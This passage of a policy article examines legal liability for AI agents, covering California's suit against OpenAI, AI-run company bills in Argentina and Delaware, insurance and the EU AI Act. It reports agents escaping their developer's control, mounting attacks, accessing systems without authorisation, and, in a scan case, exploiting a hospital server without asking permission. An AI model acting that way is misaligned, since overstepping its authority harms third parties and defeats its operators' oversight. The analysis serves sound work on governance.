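Bonta sued OpenAI on two claims, neither of them for negligence. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, for misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other people's systems. The other is for public nuisance, which concerns conduct that affects a community or a large number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California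 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted each of the 700 attacking agents separately, each defendant would still owe only $1.75 million. The state's other requests matter much more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and the court to order safer testing and better monitoring.

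### Making the agent a legal person

Some scholars would make the agent itself answerable by treating it as a legal person, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Hadfield and colleagues explain that a legislature could choose which of these powers an agent gets, and could attach duties such as obeying the law, staying loyal to its principal and paying tax. Businesses might be more willing to deal with an agent if they could sue it for breaking a contract. Arbel and colleagues' A-corp, the AI-run company described earlier, is one version of this approach.

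*Beyond Personhood* (2025) raises the objection that giving an AI formal legal status makes little sense because it has no interests of its own. But companies are legal persons even though they arguably have no interests apart from those of the people behind them. A more practical worry is that owners could move their liability onto an agent with no assets.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill in June 2026 to create "non-human corporations". It would recognise an "automated company" that uses autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* reports that the company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that the company would still need a human administrator and would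 be liable for harm its AI caused. The legal person would therefore be the company, not the agent.

The academic proposal behind the bill included insurance, an off switch and a committee of people who would share liability with the company. An AI specialist whom Pessarini interviewed for *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* said the bill doesn't specify any of these. Owners could lose their personal assets if they caused harm intentionally, but another interviewee, a lawyer, doubts that victims could prove intent when an algorithm made the decision.

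The Senate's committees resumed work on the bill in August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026), and it was still in committee in late September. The bill isn't among the measures in Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026), a report on the Senate's votes in late November.

Delaware's draft bill would allow an "Artificial Intelligence Company" to have an AI agent as its manager and no directors or employees. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that a human or another company would own it and supply its capital. The owner wouldn't be liable for the company's debts unless they failed to keep it adequately capitalised or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of law.

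These companies would operate in a 30-month trial under a committee of state officials. They would have to tell business partners that they were autonomous, check each activity against built-in limits and keep a detailed log. They could do any lawful business except banking. The legislature can consider the draft when it returns in January 2027.

Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, says the state's initiative on AI-run companies aims to "define where exactly liability lands", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’: Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative*. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, fears the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors, TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports. Delaware has a financial interest in the plan, since company fees and taxes provide about a third of its revenue.

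Suppose the start-up in the scan case were one of these companies. The patient could take its £200,000, but to hold the owner personally liable she would probably have to show that this was too little capital. The owner would reply that nobody expects a booking agent to cause a £3 million injury, and the unpredictability of the harm would then protect the owner as well as the company.

An ordinary limited company already gives its owners much of this protection. But it has directors, whom a court can question and sometimes hold personally liable. A company run by an agent might have nobody in that position.

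### Rajagopalan's argument

Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding anyone responsible for what agents do, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, the law has treated some non-humans as persons, including companies, Hindu idols, rivers and waqfs (Islamic endowments). Each had human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can act without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human fills such a role.

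Rajagopalan tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability in three situations: one firm builds and deploys the agent, two known firms divide the work, or nobody can identify the builder or the deployer. All five doctrines fail at some point in the third situation, because there is no one to hold responsible. Making the agent a legal person would let the victim name it in a lawsuit, but there would still be no representative to answer the suit, no assets to pay damages and no way to stop the agent.

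Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. Agents would need to be registered, identified and verified, with proof that somebody can pay for any harm they cause and traceable records throughout their existence. Authorities would also need a way to suspend agents.

This criticism of personhood on its own is convincing, but it is weaker against Delaware's draft, which would require an owner, some capital and a log. Rajagopalan's system, like the workshop's registry, would constrain fraudsters only where hosts, banks and cloud companies turned unregistered agents away.

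### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance could protect victims when an operator has no assets, as it does when a driver has none. Requiring operators to deposit a bond before running an agent could do the same. Fasken mentions insurance and parent-company guarantees as possible additions to Delaware's draft.

Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a £3 million harm. A bond covering the whole harm would cost each of them £3 million up front, which would exclude nearly every small operator. Insurance could cost much less. The expected annual loss is £3,000 per operator, so an annual premium of £4,000 would raise £4 million, enough to cover the one claim expected in an average year.

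This insurance works only if the harms are mostly independent. Many operators use the same few models, so one flaw could cause 200 such harms in a week. Insurers would owe £600 million after collecting £4 million. They would probably cap payments, exclude some kinds of harm or charge much more, and a government might have to cover the largest losses.

Insurers also need past claims to set prices, and there are few involving agents. But insurers could require live monitoring, spending limits and reliable logs before selling a policy, which would give operators an immediate reason to adopt them. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all if they have no way to manage the exposure, such as insurance.

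Insurance doesn't help when nobody knows who sent an agent. In Britain, motor insurers pay for a fund that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund could compensate people harmed by untraced agents, although careful operators would bear the cost of others' misconduct.

### Public rules

Compensation comes after harm, but governments can also set rules in advance or investigate companies without waiting for a victim to sue. Several of the current measures aren't binding, however.

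| Measure | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody, because it is voluntary guidance | Nobody, although existing laws still apply |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative of NIST, the US standards agency | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires a standard | Whoever enforces that law or contract |
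| US Federal Trade Commission investigation | No new rule, but companies must obey existing consumer law | The commission, through settlements and lawsuits |

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act. But most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain products, and systems intended for eight listed areas, such as education and justice. A ticket-buying agent would probably not be high-risk. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

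The Act's larger weakness is that it assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test in one office would have been a poor predictor of how the system behaved in the other.

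Several firms also share responsibility, and perhaps none of them has a full view of the agent. National authorities and the AI Office divide enforcement between them, which Gardhouse and colleagues think could delay action. The Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for extensive measures against misuse. But the Act's fines wouldn't compensate the patient.

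Singapore's January 2026 framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and keep people accountable for the agent. NIST's initiative, which began in February, supports industry standards and research on agent security and identity. Voluntary standards can still influence a lawsuit, because a court may treat a widely used precaution as evidence of what reasonable care requires. An operator that ignored such a standard would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

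An official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that made false promises about its agents' safety could face action even if nobody was injured.

### Checking legal authority before each act

Blycha and colleagues propose Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system that would apply legal rules while an agent works. Existing login systems can show that an agent has technical permission to use a server, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone had the authority to grant that permission.

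Under AULA, a register links each agent to at least one legal person. A machine-readable legal document states what the agent may do and can incorporate the laws in force at the time. Software checks each act against this document, and the agent's authority can be revoked. A delegation credential, by comparison, mainly records what the user allows.

The document might authorise the ticket agent to buy through one account. If the agent tried to register another, the software would refuse or ask the user. The limit of "two per person" is ambiguous, so it would be harder for the software to apply.

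The check would also have to be outside the agent's control. In the scan case, the agent used a weakness in the hospital's server and never asked for permission. AULA could have stopped it only if the operator's system had checked every command before sending it.

Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, but a host can't do this reliably when an undeclared agent uses a customer's browser. They acknowledge that parties outside the framework limit what it can do, and leave a formal threat model and empirical testing for later work. AULA could still help settle disputes between registered companies, because its records would show what authority each agent had at the time.

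### Harm across borders

The scan case becomes harder if the user is in Germany, the operator in Delaware, the developer in California and the hospital in Australia. The patient must find a court that will hear her claim, and the court must decide which country's law applies. If she wins in Australia, she may still need an American court to enforce the judgment against a company with no Australian assets.

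International law offers victims little direct help. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains that states arguably have a duty to take care when they allow agents to operate from their territory. But a private company's agent doesn't normally act for a state, and state responsibility usually covers only foreseeable harm, so a state can also avoid responsibility when an agent behaves unpredictably. No central body enforces these duties, and companies' international human rights commitments are voluntary. Victims therefore depend mostly on national courts.

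The Medicare breach crossed borders, and California's complaint against OpenAI mentions the company's access to Australian government websites. Any civil penalties would go to public funds in California, so Australia would probably have to bring its own claim to recover what the breach cost it.
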